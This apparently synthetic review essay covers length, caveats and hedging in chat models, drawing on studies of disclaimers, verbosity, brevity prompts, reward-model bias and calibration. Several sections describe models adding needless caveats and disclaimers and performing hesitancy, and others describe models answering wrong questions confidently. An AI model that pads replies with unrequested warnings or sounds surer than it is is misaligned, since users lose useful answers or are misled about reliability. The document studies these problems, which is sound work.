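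OpenAI chose the examples in its announcement, so they don't show how often caveats appeared before or after the update. The announcement gives no count of caveats, but it does give figures for factual errors, including a 26.8% reduction in one test of questions on subjects such as medicine and law when the model could search the web. It announces no change to the safety rules, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no revision of its public rules for model behaviour between December 2025 and August 2026. The company could still have changed its internal policies, or trained the model to apply the same rules less cautiously.

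### Developers' rules on length, hedging and warnings

Those public rules are in the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says that models should be thorough and complete tedious tasks, but leave out uninformative or redundant text because it wastes users' time and developers' money. They should also avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that they are an AI.

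The document's preferred reply to a question about the capital of France is "Paris is the capital of France." YapBench would give that a score of 26 against the minimal answer "Paris", so the document doesn't require the shortest possible answer. The reply it rejects describes France's history and culture before mentioning Paris's role as the capital.

Hedging has its own rule. A model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes:

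confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A needless hedge on a correct answer is therefore a fault, but a smaller one than a confident mistake. If a model can't tell which of its answers are right, hedging more often means fewer confident mistakes but more needless hedges.

Different people can override different rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), guidelines on style are defaults that a model can adjust to the context, while hard safety rules apply whatever a user or developer says. Advice on medicine, law and money falls between the two:

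| Subject | What OpenAI asks for | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Thorough answers without redundant text | Users and developers, even without an explicit instruction |
| Uncertainty | Hedges where they should affect what the user does | Users and developers, even without an explicit instruction |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Information with a short disclaimer, a referral or both | Developers |

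A model could follow the medical rule in every answer and still have a disclaimer rate of zero in Sharma and colleagues' study, because the rule doesn't require the disclaimer they looked for. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains the likely cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and recommends a doctor if the attacks are sudden or frequent, but doesn't mention being an AI.

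The rules for mental health go further. In one example, OpenAI marks "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a violation when a user mentions suicide, and prefers a sympathetic reply with crisis numbers. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were in the mental health category. This version of the rules came out after the models in the study, so it can't have caused the decline, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't regard every missing disclaimer as a failure. ChatGPT also displays a general reminder to check important facts, which Sharma and colleagues wouldn't have seen because they used the API.

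OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its release notes, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 one added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't mention a change to the rules on length or medical advice.

Models don't always follow written rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version of the spec, from 2024, already asked models to be "thorough but efficient", yet YapBench found that later OpenAI models still padded simple answers. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules or teach a model something that conflicts with them.

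Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly describes needless caveats and unrequested moralising as failures. In its published system prompt for Claude 4, Anthropic told the model not to open by praising the question. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let programmers control length more directly with a verbosity setting of low, medium or high.

### How well safety tuning explains the warnings

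Safety tuning is a fairly plausible explanation for the medical disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found significantly more of them on high-risk images than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave one for 34% of mammograms overall but for 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. The rapid fall between versions of GPT-4o and the date clusters in the homeopathy study also look like the results of developers' decisions.

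Safety tuning explains the results for medication questions less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers to them, and the 2023 models gave none. Safety tuning should produce warnings here, because many of these questions, like the one about taking ibuprofen with food, are risky even when the answer is simple. The answers may have contained other warnings, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, which the study didn't count.

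Evaluators' preferences could also have caused the decline. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects feedback from users, who disliked the caveats. If the people or models that compare answers also rate answers with caveats lower, preference training will make caveats rarer without any change in safety policy. None of the published evidence distinguishes this from a deliberate decision to warn less.

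The model's own uncertainty is a weaker explanation for disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Greater accuracy might explain the difference, but the more accurate models were also often newer and trained differently. Because the correlation compares whole models, it doesn't show that any model reserved its disclaimers for the images it was likely to misread.

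Safety tuning can't explain most padding, because companies have reduced warnings without making answers shorter. Disclaimers fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, while YapBench found that newer models gave slightly longer answers. OpenAI also addressed caveats and length in separate updates. According to its release notes, an update in May 2026 was meant to produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses", almost three months after the update that cut caveats.

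Changing the length of answers can still affect safety. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but OpenAI's automatic monitoring had detected more content that needed flagging.

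## Longer answers when the model is unsure

People who don't know an answer often talk around it. If uncertainty has a similar effect on chatbots, their wordier replies should be wrong more often. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) tested this on 14 models, all now old, including Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Verbosity compensation occurs when a user asks for a concise answer and the model gives one that could be shorter without losing any meaning. Asking for brevity is a better way to test whether uncertainty causes long answers than observing ordinary chat, where a model may write at length even when it is sure.

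### Replies that broke a three-word limit

Zhang and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each of five datasets and kept only those with a reference answer of three words or fewer. In four of them, the model had to find a fact in a research paper (Qasper), several documents (LongBench), a book or film script (NarrativeQA), or the middle of 30 documents (NQ30). The fifth, MMLU, had exam questions with the multiple-choice options as hints. They prompted the model to answer in three words, without explaining the answer or repeating the question.

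Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose. The printed examples suggest that a token here is a whole word or a punctuation mark, because "Europarl MultiUN" passed as concise while "Pig, donkey, rabbit" did not. The researchers sorted verbose replies into five types:

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
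| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Surplus detail | Which NFL player has the best time over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Surplus formatting | What types of activities occur in? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

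They looked only at verbose replies that were at least partly wrong, so the table doesn't show how models pad correct answers. The rule is also very strict. The last reply has only two words, but its quotation marks put it over the limit.

### The accuracy gap

Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that it contained. The gap for a model on one set of questions is:

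Δ = average recall of concise replies − average recall of verbose replies

Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so if anything it favours verbose replies. It also gives no credit for synonyms, so "rabbit" scores zero when the reference answer is "Bunny costumes".

| Questions | Recall, concise | Recall, verbose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 62.8% | 42.4% | 20.3 |
| LongBench | 50.5% | 41.9% | 8.7 |
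| NarrativeQA | 39.0% | 29.7% | 9.4 |
| NQ30 | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 |
| MMLU | 65.8% | 53.1% | 12.7 |

These are averages over the 14 models. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, but only about 70 of the model's replies on that set were verbose. Verbose replies did better than concise ones in seven of the 70 combinations of model and question set. Many verbose replies were still right. GPT-4o's verbose replies on MMLU had a recall of 68%, compared with 81% for its concise ones.

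Llama-3-70B had the lowest average rate of verbose answers, 13.6%, but some of the paper's other figures need correcting. The abstract gives 50.4% for "GPT-4", but this is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone, and GPT-4o's average was 29.4%. Mistral 7B's average can't be 74.2%, as printed, because its highest rate on any dataset was 63.8%. Entering its NarrativeQA rate as 144.2% instead of 14.2% produces exactly the printed average. Another table gives that rate as 41.4%. The true average is 48% if 14.2% is correct and 54% if 41.4% is.

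### How the study measured uncertainty

For open models, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gave to each token it wrote:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if each had a probability of 0.1.

For closed models, they calculated a score from the similarity between several answers to the same question (the sum of the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian). The score is roughly the number of different answers. Ten replies that all gave the same boiling time for an egg would score about 1, and ten unrelated times would score about 10.

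Uncertainty rose with length in all four models measured, three open and one closed. The paper reports higher uncertainty for verbose replies on all five sets of questions, although its graph shows only the average.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how replies began. When Llama-3-8B was asked for the average sentence length in a dataset (15.5), it gave "Average" a 48% probability of being the first word and "15" only 18%. It answered incorrectly, with "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". For a question it answered correctly with "34,432 users", the first token, "34", had a probability of 98%. The researchers suggest that when no answer stands out, the model starts with a safe, common word, which makes the reply longer because the reply can't end there.

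This mechanism is plausible, but perplexity also reflects uncertainty about wording. The second most likely opening in the first example was a quotation mark, which is unrelated to sentence length. Fei and colleagues' work on base models raised the same problem.

Uncertainty scores can also depend on answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, found that perplexity correlated with length at 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B but at −0.42 for Mistral 7B. A score based on differences in meaning between repeated answers rose with length for both models (0.44 and 0.63). This second score is better evidence of a link between length and uncertainty, because rewording an answer shouldn't change its meaning.

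### Does uncertainty cause the padding?

Hard questions could cause both padding and error. A question about a paper's results might be hard to answer correctly and hard to answer in three words. To check that the result didn't depend on which questions each model answered verbosely, Zhang and colleagues pooled the replies of all 14 models. The gaps were still between 6 and 16 points. But if most models pad their answers to hard questions, the pooled verbose replies still come mainly from those questions. A better test would compare many replies from one model to the same question.

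The three-word instruction doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers asked only for an answer as concise as possible, Llama-3-8B's gap grew from 13.6 to 17.8 points on MMLU and from 4.4 to 9.7 on Qasper. They also asked two models for worked reasoning, which they counted as verbose if any step exceeded ten tokens. Recall was 11 to 25 points lower when the reasoning was verbose.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a program that discards verbose replies and sends those questions to a stronger model. With Mistral 7B answering first and GPT-4o as the stronger model, the share of verbose replies on Qasper fell from 63.8% to 16.6%. Verbosity is a useful signal of which questions to pass on, since selecting by it worked better than selecting at random and, for this pair, better than selecting by perplexity. The drop in verbose replies doesn't show that brevity improves accuracy,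 because the stronger model would probably have done better anyway.

The remedy's results also help to show how much padding depends on the question. The final reply is verbose only if both models padded their answers to the same question. The table compares how often this happened, averaged over the five sets, with two extremes. The overlap would equal the product of the models' separate rates if their padding were unrelated, and the lower of the two rates if the question alone determined it.

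| Models | Overlap if unrelated | Actual overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and GPT-4o | 15.1% | 16.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3% | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.6% | 18.2% |

The models padded the same questions only a little more often than chance would predict, so questions that are hard for all models are unlikely to explain most of the padding. The rest could reflect each model's own uncertainty, since different models know different things, or random variation in wording.

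The extra text rarely contained the answer. Cutting Llama-3-8B's verbose replies on Qasper to four tokens lowered recall only from 44.9% to 43.1%. Cutting words can never raise recall, so this test can't show whether the extra text did any harm.

### Length as a warning sign in later studies

Later studies also find that wrong answers tend to be longer. On short factual questions in *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone ranked a wrong answer above a correct one about 67% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Mistral 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The more elaborate score based on differences in meaning did so 77% and 73% of the time. However, the study counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word fact, which could account for some of the difference in length.

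The pattern is stronger in models that write out their reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000. The wrong answers may have been longer because the problems were harder, or the extra reasoning may have introduced errors. An output limit can also create this pattern by cutting off long attempts before they reach an answer, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer even well below the limit in nearly all the models it tested.

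These averages are a poor guide to a single answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one across four tests, but the lengths of wrong and correct answers overlapped heavily. Models also differed in their usual answer length, so a long answer for one model may be ordinary for another.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length and other signs of confidence on eight newer models. On one test, when a wrong answer was compared with a correct one, the wrong answer was longer 96.5% of the time. In open-ended mathematics, length was about equally informative for the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on or off, although earlier work had attributed the strength of this signal to reasoning training. The strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training, and Althoubi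 concludes that answer format matters more than such training.

Even good signals had little practical use. Althoubi had each model answer every problem eight times and tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none reliably beat a simple majority vote.

Most of this text is mathematical reasoning, which users may never see. GRPO's weak penalty on long wrong answers could also produce the same pattern even if the model were not unsure.

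### Longer answers can also cause errors

Making a factual answer longer can itself make it less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found through controlled experiments that a smaller share of the facts in longer answers was correct. They considered whether early mistakes led to later ones, whether a long text was harder for the model to handle, and whether the model ran out of facts it reliably knew. The last explained most of the decline.

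A model might have learned only two facts about the mayor of a small town in 1911. If a user asks for five paragraphs, the model has to repeat those facts or add less reliable claims. A shorter answer should be more accurate because it can leave those claims out.

### A 26-point gain from brevity

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Asking four large models for brief replies raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and cut their median reply from 197 tokens to 78.

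That gain applies to only 115 of the study's 1,485 problems. Hakim chose these after testing 31 models, because small models had done better on them than large ones. If brevity had no effect on the other problems, the gain over the full set would be about two points.

Selecting problems this way also exaggerates the benefit. Large models had done badly on these problems with the usual prompt, so almost any new prompt was likely to help them. The small models had done well, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. One would expect both changes even if brevity did nothing. A fairer test would include a second new prompt that didn't ask for brevity.

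The results also varied by subject. A negative number in the last column means that the large models were ahead:

| Test | Selected problems | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| University science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
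| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The reversal in the paper's title is therefore based on 24 problems. Hakim attributes the large models' failures to over-elaboration, but on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, replies to the selected problems weren't significantly longer than replies to the rest.

The prompts differed in format as well as length. On multiple-choice questions, the usual prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it found no letter, so some of the gain could come from telling the models which format to use. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but misread replies would be more common among problems chosen because models had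 failed them.

The prompts may also explain why brevity didn't narrow the gap on BoolQ. The usual BoolQ prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the one meant to produce brief answers also asked for a reason, in up to ten words. Hakim instead suggests that questions about a passage need more elaboration.

Some working still helped. When Hakim asked for only the answer, the large models scored 61.7%, about five percentage points less than with brief working, and the small models fell to about 69.5%.

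### When a short answer accepts a false premise

The AI testing company Giskard found that asking for short answers could make them less reliable. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on satire and other false stories. Some system prompts asked for a short answer, for example "in a few words", and others didn't mention length. With the short-answer prompts, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the false information, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six with no significant change.

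One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country has such a plan, so the short answer "Italy" accepts a false premise, even though it looks like a good answer. Dora (2025) argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's summary of the results, that an effective rebuttal usually has to be longer.

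Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring rules accept a reply that only says the model isn't aware of the event, such as "I know of no such plan", without requiring a correction. A request for a few words may also suggest that the question has a simple answer, such as the name of a country.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of questions. Hakim's problems could be answered correctly in a few words, so long explanations mainly added opportunities for mistakes. In *Phare*, the question itself often contained a mistake, and a reply that simply filled in the missing name was wrong. Brevity can also hurt when a good answer needs several facts, as it seems to have for some models in Majithia and colleagues' test on government services.

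Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately focused on non-reasoning models, and the ones they tested are now old. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at debunking false claims put to them directly, but no better at resisting false premises hidden in a question. Giskard didn't report a new test of short-answer prompts, so it is unclear whether asking for brevity still makes this problem worse. A useful test would add "but tell me if the question contains a mistake" to the request for a short answer. If that restored accuracy, users could get brief answers that still correct their mistakes.

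## Whether hedges show what a model knows

The word "probably" is informative only if a model uses it more often when it is likely to be wrong. Preference training could weaken that link. A model learns to sound sure regardless of its accuracy if evaluators mark down hedged answers, and learns to hedge claims that are not in doubt if they favor hedging.

### How evaluators score hedged answers

Most of the evidence suggests that hedged answers get lower ratings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 pairs of questions and replies about capital cities. Each reply opened with one of 30 phrases that chat models often use, such as "I think it's".

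| Type of reply | Example | Average score | Chance of beating a plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | It's Nouakchott. | 4.03 | 50% |
| Emphatic | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. | 0.82 | 4% |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | −1.86 | 0.3% |

The last column comes from putting the averages into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a hedged reply, the result is σ(−1.86 − 4.03) = 0.3%. The reward model also scored plain replies higher than emphatic ones, so it wasn't simply rewarding confidence.

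People's choices were much less lopsided than the reward model's. Zhou and colleagues searched four sets of preference data used to train the model and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, evaluators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty and that training passes on this bias. If so, a small skew in the data became a near-certain preference in the reward model, much as it did with length.

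But the annotators may have been rejecting mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to answer exam questions and say how sure they were, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic answers were right 53% of the time. If the hedged texts in the preference data were also worse on average, people could have rejected them without minding the hedges. Differences between training stages fit the researchers' account better. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

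*One Bias After Another* separates hedging from quality by giving reward models the same answer with and without a hedge. The hedged version always began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had scored, chose between correct and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

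The older OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, but it had picked the correct answer only about half the time to begin with. The newer models lost 23 to 31 points. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest models, chose a hedged correct answer over a blunt wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged version of the same answer more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes places the hedged wrong answer above the blunt one.

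The paper also tests a correction that needs no retraining:

1. Record the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for many answers with the hedge and for the same answers without it.
2. Subtract the average state without the hedge from the average state with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer, remove the part of the internal state h that lies along p, and calculate the score from what remains:

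h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, with p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h′ would be (0, 4). The model could no longer use the first number, which represented the hedge.

After the correction, a hedge changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. When a corrected model had ranked the answers to a question correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 56% to 77% of the time. When it had ranked them wrongly, it usually scored the hedged version higher (in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set). The reward models seem to contain some information about which questions are hard for them, which their bias against hedges had hidden.

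These results concern scoring. They don't show that a chatbot trained on the corrected scores would hedge in the right places.

Training can push length and hedging in opposite directions. The OpenAssistant model's scores favoured padding but penalised hedges, so a chatbot trained on them would tend to write more and express less doubt. The four newer models penalised both, which would favour short, blunt answers. Neither pattern rewards hedges, so evaluators' preferences explain padding much better than they explain this kind of hedging.

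### Does "probably" have a fixed meaning?

Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were somewhat calibrated, since their hedged answers were right less often than their emphatic ones, but the emphatic answers were still wrong almost half the time. To use a hedge, a reader also needs to know roughly how much doubt it expresses.

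One way to find out is to treat the model's own record as a dictionary. Liu and colleagues, who had asked each model for exactly one confidence marker per answer, defined a marker's meaning by its accuracy:

meaning of a marker = correct answers containing it / all answers containing it

Suppose a model takes two tests, with these invented results:

| Marker | Right on the geography test | Right on the law test |
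|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 90% | 60% |
| "Probably" | 80% | 50% |
| "Perhaps" | 60% | 30% |

A reader who learned from the geography answers that "probably" means an 80% chance of being correct would overestimate the accuracy of "probably" answers on law by 30 percentage points. Even "certainly" is less reliable on law than "probably" is on geography. But the words rank in the same order of accuracy on both tests, so a reader could still use them to compare two answers about law.

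Real markers were less orderly than this. Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of questions. When they used the markers' accuracies on one part of a set to predict those on another part, the predictions were off by 8.2 percentage points on average. For a different set, the error was 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B did best across sets, with errors of 11.8 and 10.4 points. The order of the markers also changed from set to set, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

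Answers containing a given marker, such as "probably", tended to be more accurate on question sets where the model was more accurate overall (an average correlation of 0.76). Some correlation is unavoidable, because answers with a common marker make up much of the overall score. But the accuracy of answers containing "probably" still depends partly on how hard the subject is for the model, and a user who switches between subjects has no easy way to know that.

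A model could also use hedges consistently to express its own doubt, even if that doubt is a poor guide to the facts. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, defining a marker's meaning by the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. If a model writes "The mayor was probably a brewer", they have it answer the question several more times, and an LLM judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the sentence. If two out of ten do, the model's confidence in the sentence is 0.8. They define the meaning of "probably" as the model's average confidence in all the sentences that contain it.

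This measures how settled an answer is. A model that gives the same wrong name every time gets a confidence of 1.

Liu and Cohan applied the method to 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The table shows five of the models. Spread is the standard deviation of the markers' meanings divided by their average, so a low figure means the model's markers stand for similar levels of confidence.

| Model | Error on the same question set | Error on a different set | Spread | Rank correlation between sets |
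|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The two newest Gemini models had the steadiest markers but also the lowest spread of the 13 models. A model whose "perhaps", "probably" and "certainly" all stood for 95% confidence on every test would have errors close to zero, but the words would be useless. Qwen3-32B was almost as steady with twice the spread, and its markers kept their order much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

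Most of that order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left it out, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.86 to 0.39. The drop was large for all but a few models, so for most of them the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

People can use reliable hedges well. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a quiz on obscure capitals with an AI called Marvin. In each round, players could rely on Marvin's answer or look it up. Relying on Marvin gained them a point if the answer was right and lost them one if it was wrong, while looking it up scored nothing. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and was emphatic only about right ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

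In another version, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly only 86% of the time in the later rounds, although Marvin's markers had become reliable again. When Marvin instead gave five hedged right answers, players recovered to 98%.

Players in a separate test relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. So if training removes the hedge from a doubtful answer, readers will tend to take the answer as certain.

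### Guessing, hedging and declining to answer

A model that doesn't know who was mayor of a small town in 1911 can guess, with or without a hedge, or abstain by saying it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests reward guessing over abstaining and so reinforce overconfidence in post-training. If a test penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank one, guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 5%.

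Their test, which the company Artificial Analysis runs, subtracts points for wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an abstention scores zero, a model with probability p of being right can expect this from guessing:

expected score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

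Guessing therefore pays only when p is above 50%. The quiz with Marvin had the same payoffs.

The test also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions that it didn't get fully right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% at high effort.

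To see what this means for a user, suppose two models with these rates each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partly right answers:

| | Model with a rate of 59% | Model with a rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 236 | 16 |
| Declined to answer | 164 | 384 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

The real models differ in how much they know, so the rate alone isn't enough to rank them. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. It still comes first overall because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge.

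Developers can change how much a model guesses without making it less knowledgeable. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

None of these figures shows how often the models hedged. The scoring has no category for a hedged answer, so if the year is wrong, "probably 1911" scores the same as "1911". Hedging can still matter a lot to a reader, who gets a name or date to check and can decide whether it is good enough. If the model abstains, the reader can't make that decision. A guess at the mayor's name with a 40% chance of being right might be welcome to someone searching an archive, who can look for that name first, but not to someone about to engrave a plaque.

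Hedging is more flexible than abstaining, but it works only if the reader can tell whether "probably" means a 40% or an 80% chance of being right. When a model's hedges are poorly calibrated and the reader can't check the answer, "I don't know" is safer.

### Hedging as performance

A model may also hedge because careful writers do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) tries to separate this performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of doubt. Genuine markers include words such as "may" and "probably", mentions of the evidence, and phrases that limit a claim, such as "judging by the biopsy results". Performed markers either call a subject complex without saying why ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers") or mention a condition or viewpoint without spelling it out ("From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible").

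Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four chat models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives the ratio of the group averages.

| Writers | Genuine markers per 100 sentences | Performed markers per 100 sentences | Genuine markers for each performed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Non-experts | 18.2 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Chat models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 2.1 |

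Performed markers appeared about twice as often in the models' writing as in that of either human group, but most of the models' markers were genuine. The models did not differ significantly from one another on the study's combined measures. Although the prompt told the models to take a clear position, 24% of their essays ended by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% of the experts' essays.

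The paper's own ratio gives a different ranking, in which the models do better than the non-experts. Its formula adds 1 to the number of performed markers per sentence before dividing. Since that number is only about 0.1, it has little effect on the ratio, which mostly measures how many genuine markers a text contains.

The prompt also included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as easily have increased it, because a model with no particular doubts might comply by calling the subject complex. The human essays came from magazines and websites, and their writers had no such instructions. A language model could do the labelling, and Bakhshi didn't formally check its reliability against human annotators.

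A deeper problem is that the labels depend on wording. "Probably" counts as genuine even if a model writes it routinely, because the method doesn't test what the model knows. Repeated answers, as in Liu and Cohan's study, could test this. If a model hedges a claim but makes the same claim in ten out of ten new answers, the hedge probably doesn't express doubt about it.

In a short forum post, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement when the right answer is simply "yes" or "no". Horn quotes Claude Opus 5.5 as calling a claim literally wrong while adding that "a weaker version of it is plausible and worth taking seriously". Horn says such phrases appear constantly and have little to do with whether the claim is true.

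This is one user's observation, without a count or a comparison between true and false claims. Unnecessary caveats are also easier to remember than useful ones. Horn offers three possible causes: an attempt to avoid flattering the user, an imitation of how knowledgeable people talk, and reinforcement learning that rewarded caveats.

The last of these need not conflict with the evidence that reward models penalise hedges, because evaluators could easily dislike a hedge that admits ignorance, such as "I'm not entirely sure", and reward one that sounds discerning, such as "a weaker version is plausible". Neither Zhou and colleagues nor *One Bias After Another* tested the second kind.

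Some hedges that look habitual are warranted, because experts may disagree or the user may have left out something the answer depends on. Bakhshi allows for the first case, citing an essay that leaves open what dark matter consists of because current detectors can't settle the question. The second case is harder to recognise from a single sentence. Bakhshi lists "It depends on how one defines causation" as a performed hedge, but it would be a good start to an answer that went on to give two definitions and say what follows from each. Similarly, "it depends on the egg" is of little use unless the next sentence gives times for a small egg and a large one.

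A model can use hedges like these when it is confident, for example, that historians disagree about a date or that an egg's boiling time depends on its size. If a model's hedges don't predict its mistakes, some may be empty, but others may accurately describe an unsettled question. The phrase that annoyed Horn could be either, depending on whether the answer went on to specify the weaker version.
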